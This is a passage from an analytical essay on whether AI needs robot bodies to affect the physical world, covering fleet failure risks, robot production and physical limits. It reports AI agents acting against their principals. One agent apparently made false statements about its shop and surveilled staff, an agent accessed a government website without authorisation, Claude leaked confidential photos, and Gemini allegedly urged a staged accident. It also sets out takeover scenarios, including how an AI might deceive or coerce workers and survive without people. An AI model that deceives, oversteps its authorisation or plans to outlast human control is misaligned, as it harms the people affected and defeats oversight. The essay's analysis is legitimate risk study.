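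They place the danger somewhere between ordinary product safety and the disasters that concern much of their field, and they say explicitly that they are not predicting a global catastrophe. They concede that their case is weakest on how groups of robots behave, because few people have studied it.

The comparison with computers works well for faulty updates and server outages, which reach every machine at once. It works less well for flaws in the weights, because robots in different places rarely meet the same rare situation at the same moment. No one has confirmed that a flaw in a model's weights caused any of the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan, though the stoppages at construction zones come closest to being an example.

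Whether risk grows faster than the fleet also depends on how harm adds up. The expected number of failures, Np, grows in proportion to the fleet, but harm grows faster if failures make one another worse, as when stalled cars block the tow trucks. Suppose a day's harm is proportional to the square of the number of failures. The average of that square is the variance plus the square of the mean. For 10,000 robots with p = 0.001, this average is about 110 when failures are independent and about 10,100 when ρ = 0.1, so the average harm is about 90 times as great although the average number of failures is the same. SFMTA reasons similarly when it asks for emergency plans that expand with the number of driverless cars.

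### Remedies and their costs

Operators can make robots less likely to fail together, but every method has a drawback. The simplest is to release updates in stages, but this delays fixes and can't reveal a problem that appears only when the fleet is large. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. A trial with 50 cars would not have shown what happens when several hundred send requests at once.

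An operator could also run different models within one fleet. If k equal groups have policies whose failures are unrelated, the variance becomes

Np(1−p)[1 + (N/k − 1)ρ]

With ten groups of 1,000 robots, the standard deviation drops from 100 to about 32. But the operator has to train and test ten policies, and if each group learns only from its own robots, each policy gets a tenth of the data. In the phone-packing experiment, the policy trained with 16 robots failed eight times as often as the one trained with 96. The groups could share their data, but then their policies would probably learn more of the same mistakes. Different models also don't help if they all run on the same servers.

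Barez wants safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. If the policy makes a dangerous movement with probability p, and an independent safety controller misses it with probability s, the chance of harm is

p × s

With p = 0.001 and s = 0.01, that is one in 100,000, but only if the controller fails independently of the policy. If they use the same camera, dirt on the lens can impair both at once. And if every robot carries the same controller, a flaw in it is also a common cause of failure across the fleet.

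Such a layer also restricts what the robot can do. Alt and colleagues note that most physical tasks require contact, and that safety fences prevent robots from working flexibly alongside people. For example, a robot can't help a patient out of bed if its arms can't enter the space around the patient.

Robots also need something safe to do when they lose their connection. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, which works only for cars that can receive the message. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire. Developers therefore have to test that a car that has lost contact can park without human help.

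Keeping robots permanently offline would protect them from server outages and many intruders but make them harder to correct. Alt and colleagues note that shutting down or changing a fleet may require visits to warehouses, hospitals and people's homes. DJI fixed its servers within days, but sending technicians to thousands of homes in 24 countries could have taken months.

The second half of the fifth premise is therefore true of mechanical damage but often false of faults in models, servers and credentials. The body still limits how much harm each failing robot can do. The total harm also depends on how many robots share the fault, and an operator can lose at most its whole fleet at once.

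## How many robot bodies are there, and what can each one do?

A shared model can act on the world only through robots that have already been built, although copying its weights to another one takes minutes. The sixth premise, that an AI acts in one place at the speed and strength of its machinery, is true of a single robot. A model that runs in many robots can act in as many places as it has suitable bodies, so the number of bodies matters as well as what each can do.

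### Counting the machines

Apart from household vacuum cleaners, most of the world's robots are factory arms. The International Federation of Robotics' September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, reports 5 million in operation in 2025, up 9% from 2024. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones in 2025, 354,000 of them in China. Since the total rose by only about 410,000, roughly 190,000 old robots must have dropped out of the count. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

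Manufacturers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to IFR. Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Amazon's warehouse fleet passed one million robots in 2025. Robotaxi fleets are far smaller. Waymo, one of the largest operators, had about 2,500 cars in November 2025.

| Kind of robot | In use | Recent output | Typical work |
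|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million | Over 600,000 in 2025 | Programmed movements at one station |
| Amazon's warehouse robots | Over 1 million | Not known | Moving shelves and parcels |
| Waymo's robotaxis | About 2,500 in late 2025 | Not known | Driving passengers |
| Humanoids | About 54,000 at most | Over 38,000 in nine months of 2026 | Performing, research, recording data |

The humanoid total is a rough sum of the robots counted in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. It leaves out the few from earlier years and includes any that have since been scrapped.

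### Where the humanoid figures come from

On December 4, 2026, several outlets reported that more than 16,000 humanoid robots had shipped in the third quarter, bringing the year's total to over 38,000. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) and 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) both attribute the numbers to the market research firm Counterpoint Research, so the reports reflect a single estimate. That estimate is consistent with the firm's August figures, which were over 22,000 shipments in the first half and a forecast of more than 50,000 for the year (Counterpoint Research, 2026). Reaching that forecast would take about 12,000 shipments in the fourth quarter, fewer than in the third.

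Other sources give different totals for the same half-year. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites a figure of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC.

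The counts probably differ partly because they define humanoids differently. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives more than twice the federation's figure of about 7,000 for that year. The federation counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres that are meant for commercial and professional work other than research and entertainment. The G1, which accounts for most of the humanoids sold by the Chinese company Unitree, is about 130 centimetres tall. A count of bodies that could work at an ordinary kitchen counter would be closer to the federation's figure.

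The reports about Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, are harder to reconcile. In January 2025, Elon Musk said that Tesla internally planned to build roughly 10,000 that year, though he expected it to fall short and build several thousand. Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia, which found that Tesla and its rival Figure AI each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025. Tesla was also not among the five largest suppliers in the first half of 2026, when the fifth, Leju Robotics, shipped only 650. Tesla could have built more robots than it shipped, because prototypes kept in its own laboratory may not count as shipments, but these counts don't support a figure in the thousands.

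### Shipped, working and general

Not every shipped robot is put to work. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of humanoids went into entertainment, research and recording training data, according to Counterpoint Research. About 19% went to jobs such as guiding visitors and serving in shops. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots, some of them in pilot projects. IDC (2026) similarly reports that over 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

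Fewer still can run a general policy, one that does many different tasks on instruction. The robot needs cameras, usable hands, and either a good enough computer or a fast connection. A small humanoid without working fingers can dance well, but no software update will let it fold a shirt. The federation adds that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often require teleoperation. When a person operates the robot remotely, they supply some of the skill that the model lacks.

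Most of the 5 million factory arms repeat movements that engineers programmed, but many are strong and precise enough to do more. The UR5e arms that folded shirts under π0.7, for example, are a standard industrial model. Some existing arms could therefore run a general policy if they were fitted with cameras, a gripper and new control software. But an arm bolted to the floor behind a fence could still work only on what comes within reach. It is unclear how many arms could practically be converted, and I would not assume that all 5 million are available for this use.

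### What limits production

Factories built those robots and could, in principle, build many more. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) divides a humanoid's cost among systems that include actuators, hands, sensors, computers, batteries and the skeleton. An actuator is a motor with the gears and electronics that turn its spin into a joint's movement. A humanoid needs more actuators than any other part.

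If a humanoid has 30 powered joints, the 50,000 humanoids forecast for 2026 will need 1.5 million actuators. A typical factory arm has six joints, so the 600,000 arms installed in 2025 needed about 3.6 million, although the two kinds aren't interchangeable. A million humanoids a year would need 30 million actuators, about eight times as many as the arms did. To make that many, suppliers would need more of the machines that grind gears and screws to within thousandths of a millimetre, and those machines also take time to build.

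The motors also need strong magnets, which contain rare earths. At 3 kilograms per robot, a million humanoids would need 3,000 tonnes of magnets, a small share of the more than 200,000 tonnes made worldwide each year. The supply risk is political, because China makes most of these magnets. In April 2025, Musk said that Chinese export controls on magnets were affecting Optimus.

Batteries are much less of a problem. The Figure 02 robot has a 2.25 kilowatt-hour battery, so a million of these robots would have the same total battery capacity as about 37,500 electric cars with 60 kilowatt-hour batteries. Running them all at 450 watts each would take 450 megawatts, less than half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

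For now, demand seems to limit the number of humanoids more than the supply of parts does. IDC expected several leading companies to be able to build tens of thousands of humanoids a year by 2026, when worldwide sales were on course to reach about 50,000. The federation blames slow adoption on safety standards, training and maintenance costs, and the lack of a strong business case, especially in industry. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) describes a widening gap between practical machines and the humanoids that get the headlines.

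The price of the body doesn't explain the weak business case. AGIBOT took in close to $300 million in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and shipped 9,700 humanoids. That is about $31,000 per humanoid, even if all the revenue came from them. At that price, a robot that worked 4,000 hours a year for three years would cost about $2.60 an hour, before repairs and electricity. Few employers would turn that down if the robot did the job unaided, but if someone has to watch it all day, the employer must also pay that person's wages.

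Better policies would therefore increase sales of robot bodies, and there are already signs of this. UBTECH, a Chinese company whose customers are mainly manufacturers, raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S series to 5,000, from 2,000–3,000. Counterpoint expected logistics, manufacturing and car-making to account for 72% of installations in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics accounted for 18% in the first half of 2026.

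### Robots that build robots

People still do much of the work of building robots. If robots took over that work, each new robot could help build more, and their number might grow much faster. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages of faster industrial growth. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and factories, including their robots, could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology. Finally, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

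The yearly doubling rests on strong assumptions. AI must already do all the relevant thinking, and robots must be able to do the mining, building and repair as well as the final assembly. A simple model shows why the rest of the economy matters. Let the whole system, from mines to finished robots, produce new equipment worth a fraction r of its own value each year. If its owners put a share s of that into expansion, and a fraction d of the system wears out each year, it grows at a rate of

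g = s·r − d

and doubles in ln 2 / g years. With r = 1, s = 0.8 and d = 0.1, the doubling time is one year. If the owners put only 30% into expansion and use the rest to make things people want, it is three and a half years.

A starting point of 54,000 humanoids gives a sense of scale. After t years with a doubling time of T years, there would be

N(t) = 54,000 × 2^(t/T)

Reaching 5 million, the present number of industrial robots, takes about 6.5 doublings, and reaching a billion takes about 14. If the number doubles every year, it will reach 5 million in 2033 and a billion in 2040 or 2041. The stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, a rate that doubles it in eight years. At that pace, the milestones would take 52 and 113 years. The doubling time affects these dates far more than the starting number does, because having ten times as many robots today would save only 3.3 doublings.

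Humanoid shipments are currently doubling in less than a year. But they started from a tiny base, and people are building the robots with parts that other industries had already learned to make, so this growth is little evidence of whether robots could sustain it by themselves. According to Counterpoint, Tesla and Figure AI both plan production lines where robots do some of the work, which is still far from a factory that copies itself.

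The main objection to a fast industrial explosion is that the slowest-growing necessary input limits overall growth. If robots can double every year but the supply of copper or precision bearings can't, shortages will soon limit how many robots can be built. New mines often take more than a decade to open, partly because of permits and local opposition, which better planning may not overcome. People who expect fast growth can reply that an advanced AI would find substitutes, and that governments in an arms race would waive the permits. Both replies are plausible, but they concern a future economy in which robots can build more robots, which the 54,000 humanoids of 2026 can't do.

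### What one body can lift

However many robots there are, each has to work with its own motors. An earlier version of Digit, a warehouse humanoid from Agility Robotics, could carry 16 kilograms, and a UR5e arm can lift 5. The limit depends on how far the load is from the joint. Holding a mass m at a horizontal distance r takes a torque of

τ = m × g × r

so 10 kilograms held 60 centimetres from the shoulder needs about 59 newton-metres, before counting the weight of the arm. Held at 30 centimetres, it needs half that. A good policy can therefore get more out of a weak arm by keeping loads close to the body, as removal workers do, but it can't get past the motor's limit.

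Speed costs even more than weight. To move a load of mass m over a distance d in time t, speeding up for the first half and slowing down for the second, the arm has to apply a force of

F = 4md / t²

Moving 5 kilograms by 60 centimetres in 0.6 seconds takes about 33 newtons. Doing it in half the time takes 133 newtons, four times as much, and the peak power rises eightfold, from 67 to 533 watts. Stronger motors are usually heavier, which adds to the mass the arm has to move.

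Most robots that run learned policies aren't near these limits. When Amin and colleagues retrained their policy, the robots got more than twice as much done on some of the hardest tasks with the same motors. Hesitation and failed grasps had been slowing them down more than the limited strength of their arms. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that the median phone-packing episode in the 96-robot run took 3.2 minutes. The robots had identical bodies, so their hardware can't explain why the medians for individual robots ranged from 0.6 to 4.2 minutes.

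### Why a faster mind needs a smaller body

Faster thinking helps a robot only up to a point. A cup that slides off a table 75 centimetres high reaches the floor in 0.39 seconds. Suppose the robot's hand is half a metre from where it could catch the cup. If the robot takes a quarter of a second to react, its hand has 0.14 seconds left and must accelerate at about 50 metres per second squared, five times the acceleration of gravity. If it reacts instantly, 6.5 metres per second squared is enough. Faster thinking cannot reduce the required acceleration any further, because the hand still has only 0.39 seconds to reach the cup.

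In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of emulated human brains that could run much faster than ours, the economist Robin Hanson argues more generally that a faster mind needs a smaller body. A mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a person's would find a human-sized body unbearably slow, since raising an arm would seem to take a quarter of an hour.

Scaling explains why shrinking the body helps. Take bodies of the same shape and materials but different length L. The force that a muscle or similar actuator can exert grows with its cross-section, L², while the mass it has to move grows with volume, L³. The possible acceleration a is therefore proportional to 1/L, and the time needed to move a limb through a given angle is

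t ∝ √(L/a) ∝ L

A body a tenth as tall can move its limbs in a tenth of the time. By this rule, a mind ten times as fast as a person's would suit a body about 17 centimetres tall, and a mind a thousand times as fast would suit one of 1.7 millimetres. But these bodies would have only a hundredth and a millionth of a person's strength, so they would be no use for carrying boxes.

Fall time doesn't follow the same rule, because an object dropped from a height proportional to L takes a time proportional to √L to land. If a body is a hundredth the size and its mind runs a hundred times as fast, an object that slips from its hand lands in a tenth of the usual time, but the fall seems ten times as long to that mind.

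A model with thinking time to spare can control more large bodies instead of a tiny one, as the shared GPUs in Jiang and colleagues' factory system already do. A single arm gains little from a thousandfold increase in thinking speed because its hardware limits how fast it works, but the same computer could then serve many more arms.

### Batteries and precision

A factory arm can draw power from the wall, but a mobile robot has to stop and charge. If it works for w hours and charges for c, it is available for a share of the time equal to

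w / (w + c)

A robot that works for five hours and then charges for one is working 83% of the time, so keeping five posts staffed day and night takes six robots. A larger battery lengthens the shift but adds weight. Doubling Figure 02's battery would add 9 kilograms, using cells that store 250 watt-hours per kilogram. Swapping batteries avoids most of the wait, and UBTECH's Walker S2 can change its own in about three minutes.

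When a plug misses its socket, the cause is more likely to be the policy's perception than the arm's precision. The UR5e can return to the same position to within 0.03 millimetres, but the phone-packing policy receives images only 224 pixels wide. If the head camera covers 60 centimetres of table, each pixel spans 2.7 millimetres, about 90 times the arm's error. A wrist camera reduces this difference by getting closer.

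A robot arm becomes less precise as its gears wear. Worn gear teeth leave play in a joint, and a tenth of a degree of play at the base of an 85-centimetre arm lets the hand shift by 1.5 millimetres. Retraining might teach a policy to compensate for a small, steady error, but it won't repair the gear.

### Who repairs a million robots?

The 96-robot run offers a rare record of how often such machines break down. It had nine hardware faults, in the chassis, joints, batteries or sensors of six robots, during about 660 robot-hours of operation. The rate is

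660 / 9 ≈ 73 hours

between faults. A million robots that failed as often would have about 13,600 faults an hour. Counting only the 450 or so hours when robots were carrying out a task, the rate was closer to one fault every 50 hours.

Nine faults in one day is a small sample, so the true interval between faults could be anywhere from about 40 to 160 hours. These were also research robots, and a run of less than seven hours is too short to show which parts wear out after a year. But many of the faults were evidently minor. The median hardware fault lasted 8 minutes and the longest 72, and all 30 faults, including those in computers and networks, took up only 1.3% of the fleet's time.

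The number of people needed for repairs depends on the interval between faults and the time each repair takes:

people at work = robots × repair time / time between faults

If a million robots each had a fault every 73 hours, and each repair took one person half an hour, about 6,800 people would be making repairs at any moment, or one for every 147 robots. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take about 29,000 employees working 40 hours each. That doesn't count travel, which could easily take longer than the repair when the robots are in people's homes.

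Production machines ought to do much better. Makers of industrial arms often quote tens of thousands of hours between failures. At 50,000 hours, a million robots would have 20 faults an hour and keep ten people busy. But those arms do simpler work in cleaner conditions, and humanoid makers have not yet published comparable rates from customers' sites. The figure for a household humanoid could be anywhere in this wide range.

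If robots could repair one another, repairs would occupy less than 1% of the fleet, even at the research robots' rate. They would still need spare parts, and replacing a worn hip joint is much harder than packing a phone.

### Which limits bind now?

The sixth premise is correct about a robot's body but only partly correct about a shared model. Each robot is in one place, and its machinery limits its speed and strength no matter how much learning the fleet shares. But the same model can run in thousands of places, and its performance at the job is the main limit on most of today's robots. The table shows where each limit applies.

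| Limit | Applies to | Does it bind now? |
|---|---|---|
| Being in one place | Each body | Yes, for each robot, but not for the model |
| Lifting strength | Each body | For heavy loads; seldom for household objects |
| Speed of movement | Each body | Seldom, since hesitation and errors usually cost more time |
| Falling or fast-moving objects | Each body | Yes, when the robot has to catch or dodge something |
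| Battery life | Each body | For mobile robots on long shifts |
| Mechanical precision | Each body | Seldom on good arms; more often as gears wear |
| Number of suitable bodies | Fleet | For presence, yes, mainly because demand is low |
| Parts and factories | Fleet | Not at 50,000 humanoids a year; probably at millions |
| Repairs | Fleet | Hardly in the 96-robot run; possibly in a very large fleet |
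| Delay in replies from a server | Fleet | For quick reactions |
| Training data | Model | For skills with few recordings |
| Reliability in unfamiliar places | Model | Yes, for most general-purpose work |

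## Can an AI affect the physical world without robots?

A robot's strength and speed limit only what an AI does through that robot. The seventh premise, that the AI has no other way to act and would be powerless without the robot, is true of a model whose only outputs are motor commands. But many AI systems have other outputs. In 2026, without needing a robot body, such systems hired shop workers, designed thousands of biology experiments and entered a government website without permission.

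### Outputs other than movement

An output channel is any connection through which a model's output can change something outside the computer that runs it. A narrow policy such as π0 has one, which carries motor commands to a robot arm. If somebody unplugs the arm, the commands have no effect, and the policy has no other channel, such as email, through which to act.

This is true even though many policies began as models that could write. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit founded in 2026, describes a popular way to convert them. Developers take the text fragments that the model uses least and redefine them as movements. The finished policy keeps some of the model's general knowledge and might still be able to produce a sentence, but nobody would receive it unless a developer had connected the model's text output to something.

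Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 shows what happens when developers do connect it. The system has a planner and an action model, and the planner has at least four channels:

- It writes replies to people.
- It searches the web with Google.
- It calls functions that developers supply, which could operate other software or machines.
- It gives instructions to the action model, which moves the robot.

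Taking away the robot closes only the last of these.

A body can also make an AI's other channels more useful. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites a test by Sharrock and colleagues in which Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, steered a robot. At a user's request, Claude photographed confidential material with the robot's camera and sent the user the picture. The motors only moved the camera into position, and Claude leaked the material through a message.

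Even a narrow system may have a way to affect the world besides its own movements. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars held up traffic partly because they sent remote assistants more requests than the assistants could answer. A robot with good enough fingers could type on a keyboard, so a policy that only moves joints is limited partly by its lack of skill.

### Hiring people

An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, can get physical work done by paying people to do it. Andon Labs, a company that lets agents run small businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Luna hired two full-time workers. Luna also manages stock, prices and suppliers, while people greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited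 San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, because it doesn't want anybody's livelihood to depend on an AI's judgment alone. An AI-generated summary in the OECD incident database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists Luna's false statements about the shop, its surveillance of the staff and its attempt to hire somebody in Afghanistan.

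Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where the agent in charge advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the agent also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. The agent needed the staff for common sense as well as physical work.

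An AI agent can hire a person for a single errand through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. Agents can search for people by skill, location and price, then book and pay them. The site holds the money until the task is done. In the company's listing with Y Combinator, a start-up investor, its founder describes the business as turning people into something that software can call on.

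RentAHuman has offered little work so far. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted 303 active tasks in the site's public listings on February 20, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers, or about 1,800 per task. A reporter who spent two days looking for work there earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

Agents can hire strangers for errands, but few appear to do so; most of the customers also seem to be human. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks advertised on May 31, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Almost half required physical action. Of the 779 tasks, 676 were labelled as posted by people and only 72 as posted by agents or bots, and those 72 came from 20 displayed names. More than half of all the tasks were already marked "cancelled".

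As evidence that the job had been done, 37% of the listings required the worker to send a photo and 31% required proof of identity. An agent with no camera at the scene has to rely on such evidence, which a dishonest worker could fake.

### Operating equipment and laboratories

Some machines accept instructions directly from software. In 2018, DeepMind described an AI that controlled the cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and sent the best settings back to the site. A local control system checked them against safety limits before applying them. The energy used for cooling fell by about 30% on average. An earlier version of the AI had only made recommendations for staff to carry out. With the new version, staff mainly supervised and could take back control at any time.

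That AI used equipment built for one job. A general model can do more with an automated laboratory, where one set of machines can run many different experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) announced the results of a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell contents and chemicals, without living cells.

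Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 wrote a file specifying 78 mixtures for each plastic plate, with four copies of each mixture. A program rejected any design that the laboratory couldn't carry out. Ginkgo's software turned the rest into instructions for machines that dispensed the liquids, kept the plates at the right temperature and measured how much protein had formed. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round.

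Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. (OpenAI's announcement gives totals of more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates.) The cost of the protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best of $698.

People prepared the chemicals, loaded and unloaded the machines, and adjusted solutions that the machines dispensed badly. They bought many of the ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. Between rounds they improved the DNA and the cell extract, and they gave GPT-5 the paper describing the previous record. The saving therefore came from both GPT-5 and people, and it applies to one protein.

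GPT-5 never controlled the motors of the robot arms in Ginkgo's laboratory. It sent a file and waited, as a customer might. Somebody could still defend the seventh premise by calling the laboratory GPT-5's body, but if every machine that carries out an order counts as a body, including a printer, the premise is no longer about robots.

### Effects through software alone

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* that the agent was researching public spending on medicines during a test. The agent reached aggregate statistics and file names, and OpenAI said it had no sign that the agent had reached personal details.

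Nobody had authorised the access, although people had started the test. OpenAI apologised for the incident and its response to it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In November, his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

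The breach is weak evidence of physical influence, because no machine moved and nobody was hurt. But it does count against the premise that an AI without a robot can do nothing, since a national government is now rewriting its laws to prevent what this agent did. A similar breach of a system that controls pumps or power lines could have had physical effects.

### Could an AI do without people?

People who think that robots matter have a good reply to all these cases. Luna needed shop workers, GPT-5 needed laboratory staff, and every agent needs a data centre that people keep running. An AI that turned against people would lose their help. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

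1. An AI runs on hardware that needs electricity, cooling and spare parts.
2. Supplying these takes a vast amount of physical labour, in power stations, chip factories, mines, transport and repair.
3. Robots can't yet do most of this work.
4. The AI therefore depends on people to do it.
5. People would stop if they realised that the AI was a threat, and it couldn't force or trick enough of them into carrying on.
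6. An AI without a large robot workforce therefore can't survive a lasting conflict with people.

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon make a version of this argument in RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which includes the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers among the things an AI would need to cause human extinction. But an AI could do great harm short of extinction while people were still repairing its servers. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care whether it survives.

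Critics dispute different steps of the argument. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues that an AI would not need much labour. He expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to design microscopic machines that copy themselves, with a few unwitting people helping at the start. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), relies less on new technology. He argues that AIs without bodies could earn money, recruit human allies through payment, deception, threats or promises, and use those allies to get property and equipment.

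#### How much labour?

Yudkowsky's answer depends on machines of a kind nobody has built, which may be impossible or take decades to develop. But even without them, an AI could need much less labour than today's economy uses, because most of the world's workers feed, house, teach and care for other people, and an AI wouldn't need any of that for itself.

It also wouldn't need everything at once. The table gives rough times for a large data centre cut off from each kind of supply.

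| Supply | How soon a stoppage would matter |
|---|---|
| Cooling | Minutes |
| Electricity | Hours or days, once batteries and generators run out |
| Repairs to servers and cooling equipment | Weeks or months, and then gradually more |
| New chips | Years |

Suppose 5% of the chips fail every year and nobody replaces them. After t years, the share still working is

0.95ᵗ

which is 77% after five years and 60% after ten. Chip factories are among the hardest things in the world to run without people, but an AI could manage without them for years. Power is the more urgent problem. A coal-fired station needs fuel deliveries and a staff, while solar panels and batteries can run for long periods with little attention. The dependence on labour is therefore real, but how quickly it would stop an AI varies a good deal with where its electricity comes from.

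#### How soon could robots supply it?

Suppose that a stripped-down industrial base needs 10 million people working 40 hours a week, or 400 million hours of work. A robot that is available 83% of the time can work about 140 hours a week. If it works half as fast as a person, it replaces 70 hours of human work. The number of robots needed is

400 million / 70 ≈ 5.7 million

The roughly 54,000 existing humanoids could supply less than 1% of that, even if they could do the jobs, which most can't. Supplying all of it would take about seven years if their number doubled every year, and more than 50 at the recent growth rate of industrial robots.

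The figure of 10 million workers is a guess, but even a tenfold error would matter less than the doubling time. Disagreements about when an AI could do without human labour are therefore mostly about how fast robots can multiply and how soon they will be skilled enough to run a mine.

#### Could deceived or coerced people supply it?

Deceiving a few people is much easier than deceiving millions. If each of n workers has a small, independent chance s of discovering the truth and reporting it, the chance that nobody does is

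(1 − s)ⁿ

If s is one in a thousand, ten workers would keep the secret 99% of the time. With 10,000 workers, the chance that they would all keep it is about one in 22,000. An AI could survive some exposure, since people often ignore warnings, but it couldn't count on running an industry in secret.

An AI might not need secrecy to get people to do physical work for it. Luna's two workers have ordinary jobs at a shop that newspapers describe as AI-run. Millions of people might work for AI-run companies in the same way, and would have no reason to stop as long as they were paid and nothing seemed wrong. Such jobs would become normal in Forethought's first stage of industrial growth, in which AI directs human workers.

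Coercion could also work for longer than the argument assumes. A worker who refuses alone loses a job, or worse, and the power station keeps running. Refusal is effective only if many people do it together, and governments that harmed their own citizens have often prevented that. But those governments relied on police and soldiers, who sometimes changed sides. An AI without robots would also need human enforcers, so it would still depend on some people's willingness to cooperate.

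Today's agents would struggle to manage such a workforce in any case. Before a conference in June, about 25 Fortune journalists tested an Andon Labs agent called Vendo by asking it to buy supplies. Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. But this software weakness is likely to disappear much sooner than the shortage of robots.

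An AI's dependence on human labour is a good reason to doubt that a hostile AI could replace people soon, but it does not show that an AI without robots is harmless. This dependence protects people only if they notice the danger in time and can agree to stop work.

### Does a body make an AI more dangerous?

To cause harm in the physical world, an AI usually has to persuade a person to act, which the Physical AI Safety Institute calls a bottleneck. If this need for human cooperation is a check on AI, a robot body weakens it, which is why the institute calls the body a "risk amplifier."

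The institute's example comes from a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini gave a man the address of a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck. The truck never came, so he gave up and went home. The institute argues that a model with a body would not have needed him. It adds that this behaviour arose in a long conversation with one person. It knows of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals without such a conversation, but household robots would have long conversations too.

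Perlo and colleagues emphasize how directly a robot acts. A reader may notice a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but a robot that misunderstands a request may hit somebody before anyone notices. If an attacker tricks a robot into doing something dangerous, the harm can be impossible to undo. Mobility adds another risk, because a robot's cameras and microphones can go where fixed ones can't.

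The Physical AI Safety Institute thinks that few people are working on the safety of AI models for general-purpose robots. By its count, companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build these robots and their models, while dedicated funding for the models' safety is close to zero. The institute is asking for donations, so it has an interest in saying this.

The opposing view is that robots add little to what capable software can already do. Karnofsky's argument tends to support this view, because the AIs in it defeat humanity without starting from robots. Even some who worry about AI with robot bodies offer it some support. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many of the risks they list extend those of AI without a body. The institute concedes that today's best AI systems could more easily get people to do something than do it with a robot.

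Suppose an AI's plan has n physical steps in a row. If the AI asks a different person to do each step, and each person agrees and succeeds with probability q, the plan works with probability qⁿ. If robots do the steps and each step succeeds with probability r, the plan works with probability rⁿ. Robots are the better choice only when r is greater than q.

An AI that wanted parcels collected would do far better to pay people than to use robots. People might complete each step of a harmless-looking errand 90% of the time, so ten steps would all succeed 35% of the time. At GE-Act 2.0's 44% success rate in unfamiliar surroundings, robots would complete ten steps in a row about once in 3,700 attempts.

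People are more likely to refuse a step when the harm is obvious. If only one person in ten would agree to it, a robot with a 44% success rate is more dependable than a person, and it won't report the request to the police. A robot's model may have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but Claude's willingness to photograph confidential material suggests that such training doesn't always carry over to robots. RAND's scenario of hijacked fleets is also alarming because nobody would have to agree to take part.

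Robots therefore add little today to an AI's ability to get ordinary work done, but they add more when the work is something people would refuse to do. Their share of the danger should grow as robot control policies become more reliable, because r will rise while people's willingness to help with an obvious crime probably won't.

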